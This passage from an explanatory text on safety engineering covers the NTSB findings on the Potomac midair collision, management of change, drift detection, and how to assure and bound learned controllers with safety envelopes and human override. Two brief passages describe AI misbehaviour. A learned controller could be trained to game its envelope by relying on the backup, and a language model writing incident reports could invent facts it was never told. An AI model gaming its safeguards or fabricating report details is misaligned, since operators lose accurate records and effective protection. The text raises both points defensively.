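| Radar, mainly for traffic efficiency | 348 within 500 feet, 2018–2025 | FAA air traffic organisation |
| Army near-miss reports | None, 2019–2025 | Army |

The 15,214 encounters were 1.6 percent of commercial operations at the airport over that period. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Radar data also showed that over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through the part of Route 4 where the collision occurred exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The Army did not know how common the problem was.

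*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so analysts could not easily compare airports or set a threshold for requiring action.

### Why the warnings did not lead to action

One common indicator made the airport look safer than average, but it missed encounters in the last part of the approach, where jets crossed the helicopter route. The indicator is based on the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which first alerts pilots to nearby traffic and then, if necessary, commands them to climb or descend. The airport had 13.9 of these commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The indicator missed the encounters because the system does not issue commands below 900 feet, and about half of the airliners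 using the airport did not record the earlier alerts.

The FAA's national monitoring did not identify the airport as an outlier either, because it combined all traffic and did not analyse helicopters separately. Another program flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy explains that reviewers mostly checked whether controllers had followed the rules. They classified none of the 874 as near collisions. Aircraft could legally fly close together under visual separation, so checking compliance was a poor way to assess risk.

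After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a working group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the adjacent section of Route 4. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members recalled getting no explanation from senior management. The group also asked for warnings on the helicopter chart at places where conflicts were likely. The FAA refused because its charting rules used the term "hotspot" only for hazards on the ground.

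Homendy concludes that the FAA should have recognised the audit results as signs that controllers were having to compensate for too much traffic. Controllers described a "make it work" attitude, using every available method to keep aircraft moving. An audit that recorded only their departures from procedure would have led to more training on the procedure.

The information also did not reach everyone who could have used it. Helicopter operators usually did not know when they had triggered a collision warning in an airliner, and one that found out changed its procedures. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and flight data, but it had no access to the radar counts, and data pooled through ASIAS took three to six months to reach it. The confidentiality that persuades pilots and airlines to contribute also limits sharing, and even the NTSB received only summaries of the pilots' reports.

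The danger is easier to see in hindsight. Close calls with helicopters made up 85 of 16,116 pilots' reports about the airport, or about one in 190, and many of the radar encounters may have involved pilots who could see each other. But a reviewer could have calculated the 75-foot gap from the helicopter chart and the glidepath, without any statistics. FAA rules required a review of the route every year, but the agency could not produce a record of one.

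### Findings on the FAA's and the Army's systems

The FAA's air traffic organisation had a well-documented safety management system with all four of ICAO's components. Homendy reports that the organisation had repeated opportunities to identify the collision risk, but that its data analysis and risk assessment missed it. The FAA told companies to share hazard information with outside parties, but did not require its own local safety councils to include outside parties.

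Controllers told investigators that they were comfortable filing confidential reports, but some staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". Susan Shoemaker, who worked in quality control there, said in WTOP News' *How long will it take to make DC skies safer?* (2026) that she had "fought so hard to keep it from happening". Her memory of her own warnings is weak evidence, but the working group's rejected proposals support her account.

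The Army's system failed at an earlier stage because it collected almost no relevant information. Defense Department policy called for flight-data monitoring, but nobody had funded it for the helicopters. The battalion's safety officer was also a pilot and spent about three-quarters of his safety time on ground and occupational matters. Pilots in the brigade had filed no operational hazard reports in the previous year, even though investigators found a generally non-punitive climate.

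The NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the route and the data, and its failure to act on recommendations. It listed the Army's incomplete safety management system as a contributing factor. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends a standard definition of a close encounter, a public database of these encounters, prompt notice to everyone involved, and flight-data monitoring for Army helicopters.

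The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 in March 2025 and announced a single safety management system for the whole agency that December. But in September 2026 the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One dispute is over equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. This equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. A National Academies study also found that the FAA had not consistently checked whether its corrective actions worked (AVweb, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

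### Managing a change step by step

An analysis that was right when it was written can become wrong when something changes. Management of change is the required review of risks before an organisation alters equipment, software, procedures or staffing. The US process safety rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification, such as a new pump of the same type. For other changes, a typical review goes like this.

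1. Somebody recognises that the proposal is a change and describes it, including the reason for it and whether it is temporary.
2. The team finds every earlier analysis that relied on the thing being changed.
3. It reassesses the hazards and decides on any new safeguards.
4. It revises the drawings, limits and operating procedures.
5. A manager with the necessary authority approves the change.
6. The operators learn about it and practise before start-up, and an engineer checks that the installation matches the approved design.
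7. After start-up, somebody compares what happens with what the team predicted. If the change was temporary, somebody also makes sure that it ends.

Organisations often fail at the first step. Until 2023, supervisors in the Washington tower had to log the time and reason whenever one controller handled both airliners and helicopters. The tower dropped the requirement, which may have looked like a minor cut in paperwork. Homendy concludes that this made supervisors less likely to consider the risks of combining the positions. It also removed a record that auditors could have used. On the night of the collision, one controller was working both positions although the tower had enough staff to separate them.

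### Retraining a model

Suppose the plant retrains the reactor's optimiser on records from two more summers. The plant should treat this as a change rather than a replacement in kind, even though the screen, sensors and valve stay the same. A pump's specification covers nearly everything the plant relies on, such as flow and pressure. The optimiser's specification gives only its inputs, output and target temperature, so two models can both meet it and still behave differently on a hot afternoon.

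The plant should therefore treat each of these as a change: retraining the model, filtering its data differently, giving it a different target, or recalibrating a sensor that feeds it. Restarting the same version with the same settings does not count as a change. EASA proposes to ban aviation systems from learning in service, which would at least mean that each new version has a date on which somebody must approve it.

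The engineers first run both versions on 10,000 hours of past records (the figures are invented). In 9,700 hours the recommended flows are within 5 percent of each other. In 40 of the other 300 hours, the reactor was warming and the new version raised the flow later than the old one. The new version uses less water on average, so it would have looked better in a test of average performance. Past records cannot show how the reactor would have responded to the new commands, so the engineers also need to run the new version in a simulator and then for a period in advisory mode.

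The comparison helps the team decide which analyses to redo.

| Earlier analysis | What the retraining may have changed |
|---|---|
| STPA | The optimiser now stays in automatic mode up to 28 °C cooling water instead of 24 °C, and may raise the flow too late |
| Operator's chance of failure | A later response leaves her less time after the alarm |
| Protection layers | Cooling may fail more often, and the new version may use a sensor that another layer needs |
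| Alarm settings | The low-flow alarm may sound in normal operation, because the normal flow is now lower |
| Procedures and training | Written instructions still give 24 °C as the limit |

The second row can greatly affect the estimated probability of human error. The earlier estimate of 0.011 allowed the technician ten minutes between the alarm and the trip. If faster heating cuts this to seven minutes, she has only the five minutes she needs for diagnosis and two to open emergency cooling. Her time is then barely adequate, and the SPAR-H estimate rises to 0.101, even though her job, screen and training have not changed.

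A plant that retrained its optimiser every month could not carry out a full review each time, and reviewers who approve a similar form every month may stop reading it. One solution is to agree in advance on a set of tests and on the changes in behaviour that the plant will accept without a full review. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices with learned components. The tests can miss cases, so the team should add to them whenever an incident reveals one.

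Operators need to know how the machine's behaviour has changed. Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual, and many pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash. When the optimiser is updated, the technician needs to see the 40 hours in which the new version responded later than the old one, and to practise some of them in a simulator. A notice that the optimiser has "improved performance" would not help her. The most experienced operators may need this preparation most, because they have learned to predict the old version. All shifts should change over together, and the screen should display the version number.

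### Drift without a deliberate change

People's working habits can change without anyone deciding to change them. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. Controllers then believed the crew had seen the aircraft. Each time nothing goes wrong, the shortcut seems safer, and people gradually accept the gap between the rules and practice. Homendy calls this "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

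The effects of a learned component can change even if nobody alters it, because the plant around it changes. For example, deposits can build up in the cooling pipes, or a supplier's raw material can start to react a little faster. Engineers can check whether the model's inputs still resemble its training data, whether its commands still agree with an independent reference, and whether the results are getting worse. Of these, results matter most, but they may be the last to change, as they were with the clogged strainer.

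For the reference, the plant could keep the old programmed controller running without connecting it to the valve. Suppose its recommended flow normally differs from the optimiser's by 2 percent. A limit of 5 percent on any one day would catch a sudden fault but miss a slow drift. A cumulative sum chart catches slow drift by adding up small excesses. Each day the engineer calculates

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's difference − 2.5).

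The 2.5 is the normal difference plus a small allowance for random variation. The engineer investigates when the total passes 4.

| Day | Difference (%) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

No single day came near 5 percent, but the chart triggers an investigation on day 6. A lower threshold would catch drift sooner but cause more false alarms. The chart cannot catch a change that affects both controllers equally, such as drift in a temperature sensor they share.

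### AI tools for safety analysts

Organisations can also use AI within the safety management system itself. A language model could turn an operator's spoken account into a written report, which might encourage people who dislike paperwork to report. But the model could fill gaps in the account with what usually happens. If the operator did not mention a gauge, for example, the model might write that she checked it. The organisation should keep the recording and have her confirm each fact that the model added.

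In the investigation of the Potomac collision, an FAA AI model grouped reports of close calls by theme. The NTSB lists the themes as pilots' evasive action, complex airspace, poor communication, abandoned landings and runway 33. NTSB staff also read 13 reports from NASA's system one by one and found two themes missing from the model's list: controllers working two positions at once and helicopters flying above their altitude limits. Both were among the causes of the accident. The two sets of reports were different, so this is not a fair test of the model, but it is a good reason for people to keep reading some of the original reports.

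Language models can also propose hazards. In 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic braking system and an electricity system. They concluded it was not reliable enough alone but might outperform human experts if people guided it carefully. An analyst at the reactor could ask a model for every way cooling has failed at similar plants and get a useful list in minutes.

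A model's suggestions may narrow what safety engineers look for, because they come from past incidents and published analyses and so favour familiar hazards. Engineers who read them first may spend the meeting correcting the list, and a long list can make the search seem complete. If all plants use the same model, they may all miss the same hazard. Suppose ten teams working alone each find 20 hazards and together find 50 different ones. With the model, each team might find 30, but all ten together only 35. A study that counted only hazards per team would show an improvement, even though the teams together found 15 fewer.

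Evidence from outside safety engineering makes this plausible. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that AI-generated ideas made writers' short stories more creative but also more similar to one another. The effect may be weaker in hazard analysis, which has stricter methods than fiction. STPA, for example, requires a team to consider four types of unsafe command, which helps it find less obvious hazards. A sensible precaution is for engineers to list hazards before they see the model's suggestions, just as the reactor's technician should read her gauge before the AI's advice. They can then use the model to look for hazards they missed.

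### Whether safety management systems reduce accidents

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published a systematic review in 2012 of whether safety management systems improve safety. Of about 2,000 articles, only 37 were directly relevant. Organisations that had implemented a system well tended to have better safety performance, but few of the studies were of high quality, and their findings differed on which parts of a system mattered most.

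Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a company that already cares about safety is more likely to adopt a safety management system and to run it well. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel later tried to separate them by following US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international standard for occupational safety management. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries to begin with, and certification then reduced injury and illness cases by about another 20 percent. This is some of the best evidence that such systems work, but it concerns ordinary workplace injuries, which were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion at Texas City.

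A RAND study of California, also from 2012, suggests that a written safety programme does little by itself. The state requires every employer to have an injury prevention programme. Where inspectors cited employers for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years. But most citations were only for lacking a written programme, and these had no comparable effect.

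Major accidents are too rare for similar studies of a single company. Suppose an airline expects one fatal accident every ten years, and a safety management system halves that rate. The chance of a decade without an accident rises from 37 percent to 61 percent. An accident-free decade or a single accident would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the system works. Pooling data from many airlines helps, but new aircraft, better training and collision warnings arrived over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate from those of safety management systems. The Potomac collision shows that an organisation can have the policies, data and committees and still not act on a hazard its own staff have identified, but it does not settle whether these systems work.

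### Normal accidents and high reliability

Some theorists doubt that any management system can prevent accidents in certain technologies. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in the long run when a system has both complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too fast for people to step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow also saw a conflict in managing such systems, because staff need freedom to deal with unexpected interactions but tight coupling calls for strict central control.

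A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to manage both, among them the FAA's air traffic control. Their high reliability theory describes staff who treat small faults as warnings, train constantly and keep backups. Authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

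Each theory has a weakness. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not show that their habits caused those records. Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to call a system complex after an accident. Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour high reliability theory, but he found a series of close calls, some involving the safeguards, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

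The Potomac collision partly fits high reliability theory, because the controllers who knew the airspace best had identified the danger and senior managers did not defer to them. But one contributing practice is closer to what Perrow described. The tower kept helicopters on a separate radio frequency to reduce congestion, which also meant the two crews could not hear each other's transmissions.

The theories would lead to different changes at the reactor. An engineer persuaded by Perrow would remove the optimiser's automatic change of mode, or go back to the programmed controller. One persuaded by the Berkeley group would train crews to question the display and give any technician the authority to stop the feed. Going back to the programmed controller would remove the hidden change of mode, which training would not, but the reactor would then use more cooling water.

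## Why learned components are hard to assess, and how to bound them

A plant that keeps the learned optimiser because it saves water has to show that the optimiser is safe enough. The usual methods assume that engineers can trace what equipment does to written requirements, that its failures are either random (such as a worn-out pump) or design mistakes that reviewers and testers can find, and that somebody knows the conditions in which it will have to work. None of these assumptions fully holds for a learned component.

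### Where the usual methods break down

Aviation engineers write requirements for the aircraft, use them to derive requirements for each system, and use those to derive requirements for each piece of software. A reviewer can then trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. For example, the old controller at the reactor might open the valve by 4 percent for each degree above 140 °C, because a heat calculation shows that this removes enough heat. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024) says this chain breaks at the last step when the software is learned, because the lowest level of the design is then the trained model itself. The model may be a neural network, which is a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights, and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement.

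Engineers can still check that the plant's computer runs the model correctly. That check would catch a program that misreads a weight, but not a model that lowers the cooling flow at the wrong moment. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing software practices have no requirements for the learning itself.

The second assumption lets engineers protect against a worn-out pump by installing a spare. Software does not fail randomly, as Leveson and Thomas point out, so a second copy of the optimiser would make the same mistake at the same moment. A different model trained on the same records might share many of the same gaps. Reviewers can look for design errors in ordinary software by reading the code, but they can learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights. The FAA warns that a model's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable, which undermines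 any analysis that starts with a list of ways the part can fail. The agency suggests stress-testing the component extensively, then running more tests on the system and the aircraft.

Mathematical proof can recover some of what is lost. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University analysed 45 small neural networks designed for a drone collision-avoidance system. They wrote down properties the networks should have, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For each property, their program either proved that it held for every input in a given range or found an input that broke it. The reactor's engineers could try to prove that the optimiser never lowers the flow when the temperature is above 143 °C and rising. However, such proofs become harder as networks grow, and they cover only the properties somebody thought to state.

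The third assumption, that the set of conditions is known, fails less visibly. Suppose the optimiser's training records cover cooling water from 8 to 24 °C and feed rates from 60 to 100 percent. The plant has run at full feed only in winter, because it sells less in summer. Water at 23 °C with full feed is inside both ranges, but the records contain no hour with that combination. An engineer could work out from the old controller's rule what it would do in those conditions, but she would have to run the optimiser to find out what it would do.

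### Why a test accuracy is not a failure rate

Suppose the supplier tests the optimiser on 10,000 hours of records (all figures invented) and finds that it chose an acceptable flow in 99.5 percent of them. That result would not by itself justify using 0.005 as the optimiser's chance of failure in the plant's risk calculations.

| Conditions | Hours tested | Hours with a wrong flow | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
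| Usual | 9,900 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Warm water while the feed rate is changing | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

A model tends to make more errors in unusual conditions because it had fewer examples of them in training, so its average error rate describes neither ordinary hours nor unusual ones. The unusual hours may also be when the reactor most needs the right flow. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data as conditions in which an accurate model may perform differently. EASA's 2024 concept paper also notes that the error figures engineers can estimate for a model are averages, and says that linking them to the probabilities in a safety analysis is challenging.

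The operator is also least prepared in unusual conditions. Suppose the technician fails to correct one wrong flow in ten in the usual hours, but half of them in the warm, changeable hours, when several alarms are sounding and she has little practice. She then misses 2 of the 20 errors in the usual hours and 15 of the 30 in the warm ones, 17 in all. An analyst who multiplied the averages would expect her to miss about 5. That estimate is more than three times too low, even though both averages are correct, because the same conditions make both the optimiser and the technician more likely to fail.

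Accuracy also does not measure whether errors occur in a row. If the optimiser sets the flow every minute, a single wrong setting hardly matters, but ten in a row can overheat the reactor. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore carry very different risks.

Testing takes a long time to show that dangerous failures are rare. If a system runs for some period without one, the true rate could still be as high as three failures per period of that length, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The reactor's team assumed that cooling fails once in ten years. To support that figure for the optimiser by observation alone, the plant would have to run it for 30 years without a failure or any retraining. Supporting the aviation target for catastrophic failures would take three billion flight hours without one. A simulator can run faster than a plant, but its results are only as accurate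 as its model of the hot, changeable hours.

### Evidence about conditions, data and training

The operational domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and has been shown to work. EASA asks applicants to write one description of it for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. The more detailed description might add the brightness and blur of a camera image. The permitted range of one quantity can depend on another. The reactor's engineers could allow cooling water up to 24 °C at 80 percent feed but only up to 16 °C at full feed, which would exclude full feed with warmer water, the combination missing from the records. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes for writing both descriptions.

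Conditions can leave the domain during operation, for example when a sensor fails. EASA expects the system to detect this and have another way to operate safely. A short program can check the reactor's few temperatures and flows against the permitted ranges. Camera images are much harder to check, because each contains thousands of values and nobody can write down limits for all of them. Engineers may therefore use a second learned component to recognise unfamiliar images, but they then have to assess that component too.

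A learned component has no written rules to examine, so EASA's approach, learning assurance, is a set of planned activities that examine the data and the training instead. For the optimiser, the main steps would be as follows.

1. Engineers write down what the optimiser must do and in which conditions.
2. They set requirements for the records, including where each came from, how accurate its sensors were and whether the records cover the whole domain.
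3. They divide the records into independent sets for training the model, adjusting it and testing it.
4. They compare the model's error on the training records with the error they can expect on new ones. The difference is the generalisation gap, and they add a margin for it to the performance they require.
5. They look for parts of the domain where errors are concentrated, then restrict the domain or add a safeguard there.
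6. They check that the version installed on the plant's computer still meets the requirements.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The temperature at 15:02 is nearly the same as at 15:01, so if engineers assign minutes to the sets at random, the test set will contain near-copies of the training records. Holding out a whole summer would be a fairer test. The fifth step deals with the clustering that an average hides, although the plant may have too few warm, changeable hours to measure the error well.

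Learning assurance can show that engineers worked carefully, but it can't rule out a dangerous input that nobody tested. EASA therefore limits where learned components may be used. Aviation has five assurance levels, which determine how thoroughly engineers must check a part, and EASA will not at first accept learned components at the top two. Those two levels generally correspond to failures rated catastrophic or hazardous, so learned components are in effect limited to functions whose failure would be rated "major" or less severe.

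EASA's ceiling is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the rating being right. It could have allowed a learned version of MCAS, because Boeing's assumption about pilots kept the rating at "major".

### Systems that have learned and systems still learning

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing as it operates. Engineers can assess a learned system before it enters service, but they must assess each retrained version as a new system, which limits how often they can update it.

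Suppose instead that the optimiser adjusted its own weights every night using the day's results. Each morning it would be running a version the engineers had not tested. If a flow meter stuck for a week, the optimiser could also learn a false relationship between flow and temperature, and keep it after a fitter replaced the meter. The FAA therefore wants assurance of such systems to cover the learning process itself. It suggests these systems may need new rules, such as continuous monitoring or repeated certification, and treats them as a research topic for now.

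The FAA plans to gain experience with learned systems in experimental aircraft and small drones before passenger flights. Engineers can use that experience to find out which tests and documents are useful. A good record on drones would be less useful for judging a particular model on an airliner, where conditions would differ.

EASA calls its level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the FAA avoids human terms and insists that AI cannot be a co-pilot. The FAA is concerned that a pilot who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, and may be unsure who is responsible for it. The Uber test vehicle supports this concern. It discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, which no human driver would do.

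### The state of the standards in 2026

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as the reactor's trip. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, distinguishes three ways AI can be involved. AI can be part of the safety function itself, as it would be in a learned trip. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as the reactor's programmed trip does. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function.

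Guarding the AI with conventional equipment is the easiest of these to justify, because engineers already know how to assess the part that must not fail. Nemko Digital, the AI business of a certification company, lists the report's main protections as non-AI backup systems, limits on what the AI can command, and voting among several models. Voting can reject one model's odd output, but it helps little if all the models learned from the same incomplete records.

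The 2024 report describes methods but does not impose requirements. A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is being developed. Its guidance part covers the same three uses, and voting on a committee draft of the part with worked examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. The car industry already has a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024.

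Aviation's main technical standard for AI is behind schedule. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explained why engineers could not reliably apply existing standards to AI. A joint committee has since been writing a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the American and European bodies behind it, hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

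Regulators are also still drafting their rules for AI. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. The comment period for EASA's latest concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning, closed in August 2026. For now, US applicants and the FAA agree on what evidence will be enough for each project.

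### The safety envelope

A safety envelope is a set of limits enforced by a simple, separately verified mechanism, whatever the learned component commands. A monitor checks whether the system is approaching a limit. If it is, a switch takes control away from the learned component and gives it to a backup controller, which brings the system back to a safe condition. Engineers can write and review the rules for all three parts, so the case for safety no longer depends on predicting everything the model might do.

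The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. He gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software has a simpler backup based on the older 747's. The US Air Force uses a similar mechanism on the F-16 fighter to guard against pilots' mistakes. Software compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It intervenes only at almost the last moment, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

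At the reactor, the old programmed controller can serve as the backup, but the engineer needs to know when it must take over. The alarm's designers assumed a slow cooling fault that raises the temperature by 1 °C a minute, which leaves 15 minutes between the alarm at 145 °C and the trip at 160 °C. A faulty optimiser could close the valve, which would raise the temperature by 3 °C a minute and leave only 5 minutes. The technician needs about 7 minutes, so under SPAR-H's rules she is certain to fail.

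Suppose the backup needs 4 minutes to stop the rise. At 3 °C a minute, the reactor warms by another 12 °C in that time, so the backup must take over by 160 − 12 = 148 °C. In general,

latest takeover temperature = limit − (rate of rise × time the backup needs).

| Rate of rise (°C a minute) | Time from alarm to trip | Rise before the backup stops it | Latest takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 min | 4 °C | 156 °C |
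| 2 | 7.5 min | 8 °C | 152 °C |
| 3 | 5 min | 12 °C | 148 °C |
| 4 | 3.75 min | 16 °C | 144 °C |

An engineer who designed the envelope for the slow fault would set the takeover at 156 °C. With the faulty optimiser, the temperature would then pass the trip's limit and, if the trip failed, reach 168 °C, two degrees short of a runaway. The trip also has less time to work, because the reactor now warms from 160 to 170 °C in just over three minutes instead of ten. The team therefore has to check that cutting off the feed still works fast enough.

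The 148 °C figure has no margin. If the sensor may read 1 °C low and the monitor takes 20 seconds to confirm a reading, the engineer has to subtract another 2 °C. The backup then takes over at 146 °C, only 20 seconds after the alarm sounds, so the design can't depend on the technician to start it, though she will be able to watch the takeover.

The calculation must also use the fastest temperature rise that the optimiser's commands could cause, because nobody can list every command it might give. Here the engineer can find that rate by working out what happens with the valve fully closed. If the temperature rose by 4 °C a minute, the backup would have to act at 144 °C, uncomfortably close to the normal operating temperature. A mechanical stop that kept the valve slightly open would slow the rise and leave more time to respond.

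The envelope also needs its own temperature sensor and a working way to cool the reactor. If the backup uses the same valve as the optimiser, a stuck valve disables both, so they don't qualify as independent protection layers. EASA recommends a monitor with a traditional backup as one way to address the uncertainty that remains after learning assurance and explanations, but does not accept the monitor as a substitute for the safety assessment.

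### What an envelope cannot do

An envelope protects only against hazards that the monitor measures. If the optimiser overcools the reactor, the temperature stays below the limit while unreacted liquid builds up, so the monitor does not act. The engineers would need a second limit, such as a minimum temperature or a maximum calculated amount of unreacted liquid. The problem is worse for a system that interprets camera images. A monitor can check a car's speed and its distance from an object, but it cannot detect that the software has missed a pedestrian unless it has a separate way to detect her. Uber's test vehicle, a Volvo, came with its own automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians separately, but Uber had switched it off.

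Frequent switching creates hazards. Suppose the backup cools the reactor to 145 °C and returns control, and the faulty optimiser heats it again. The cycle repeats every few minutes, wearing out the valve and leaving the technician unsure which controller is active. The plant could require the temperature to stay below 142 °C for half an hour before the technician can restore the optimiser. It should also count the takeovers, since a rising number may mean that the optimiser no longer suits the plant. If the optimiser continues to learn in a simulator that includes the envelope, its training score should count each takeover as a failure. Otherwise, training could produce a controller that saves water by letting the temperature reach the limit and relying on the backup to cool the reactor.

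Some systems have no safe state to return to. The reactor has one, because an operator or a trip can cut off the feed and keep cooling. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to fly it to a runway, perhaps in bad weather and with a damaged sensor. A backup that can do this may be too complex to verify easily. Even stopping can be dangerous, as when a car halts in the fast lane of a motorway. In such systems, the envelope can prevent particular errors, such as flying into the ground, but the learned component must still be reliable enough for the rest of the journey.

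### Learned control in working buildings and plants

Companies have used learned controllers most openly where a process is slow and a conventional controller can take over. Google's data-centre cooling is a well-documented case. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind reported that a model's recommendations, which staff could accept or reject, had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. In 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would save the most within a set of safety limits.

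The company divided authority much as in a safety envelope. The data centre's operators defined the limits. The AI discarded actions if its predictions about them were uncertain, and the local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. The operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Google reported average savings of about 30 percent after several months. It gave up some savings for reliability by keeping the system within narrower limits than the equipment required.

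DeepMind later worked with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment, on two commercial sites. Jerry Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other than the existing rule-based control. The comparison measures savings well because both controllers can run in the same building. It is a weak test of safety because an overheated building usually becomes uncomfortable before it becomes dangerous.

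A chemical plant is more like the reactor. In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a distillation column for 35 days. The column separates liquids by boiling, and the controller had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not managed this, and experienced operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator and checked it against past plant data before connecting it to the column. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

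The learned controller took over the routine valve adjustments, while the operators still supervised the process. Yokogawa did not present it as a replacement for the plant's trips. This division of work matters more for safety than the length of the trial. By the same rule as before, 35 days without a dangerous failure are compatible with an average of one every 12 days. The trial could therefore show that the controller worked in normal operation, but not that the plant would be safe without its trips.

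## Whether a human who can override makes an AI decision safe

An override is a person's power to stop, reject or replace a machine's decision. Companies and officials who bring AI into physical operations often offer it as their main assurance of safety. The reactor's owner could argue that the learned optimiser is safe because the technician can always open emergency cooling. This argument holds only if five premises are true.

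1. The operator notices the bad decision.
2. She recognises that it is bad.
3. She has time to act before it does harm.
4. She has the means to change it and the authority to use them.
5. She has kept the skill to do better than the machine.

All five premises must hold on the same occasion. If each holds 90 percent of the time, given that the ones before it hold, the operator corrects 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the bad decisions. That may be well worth having, but to correct 99 percent of them, each premise would have to hold about 99.8 percent of the time.

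### Testing the five premises

People often miss bad decisions when the automation usually works, as Skitka's students and the safety driver in Tempe did. Some bad decisions also cause no visible change at first. If the optimiser fails to raise the cooling flow when it should, the figures on the screen stay the same until the reactor warms. The technician then depends on an alarm, which must have a sensor that the optimiser does not use.

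Recognising a bad decision is harder still if the AI is better than the operator on average, which is often why the organisation bought it. Suppose an AI picks the right one of two options in 99 percent of cases, the operator alone would do so in 95 percent, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 cases, they would disagree 590 times, and the AI would be right in 495 of those. An operator who overrode the AI whenever she disagreed would reduce accuracy from 99 to 95 percent. She needs a specific reason to think the AI is wrong in a particular case, such as a gauge reading that is inconsistent with its advice.

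The time an operator has to override a decision depends on the speed of the process, not on the operator's rank. If the optimiser shuts the cooling valve, the technician has five minutes to respond and needs about seven. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds. Designers of German nuclear plants addressed this problem by having automatic systems control an accident for the first 30 minutes without help from the operators.

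An override can be available and still not work. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cutout switches to stop MCAS but then could not move the stabilizer with the hand wheel, probably because of the force of the air at high speed. People with the authority to override may also be reluctant to use it. A traffic manager who rejects an AI's plan and causes delays may have to explain her decision, while a colleague who accepts a bad plan can blame the software. An organisation can check for this by counting overrides and finding out what happened to the people who made them.

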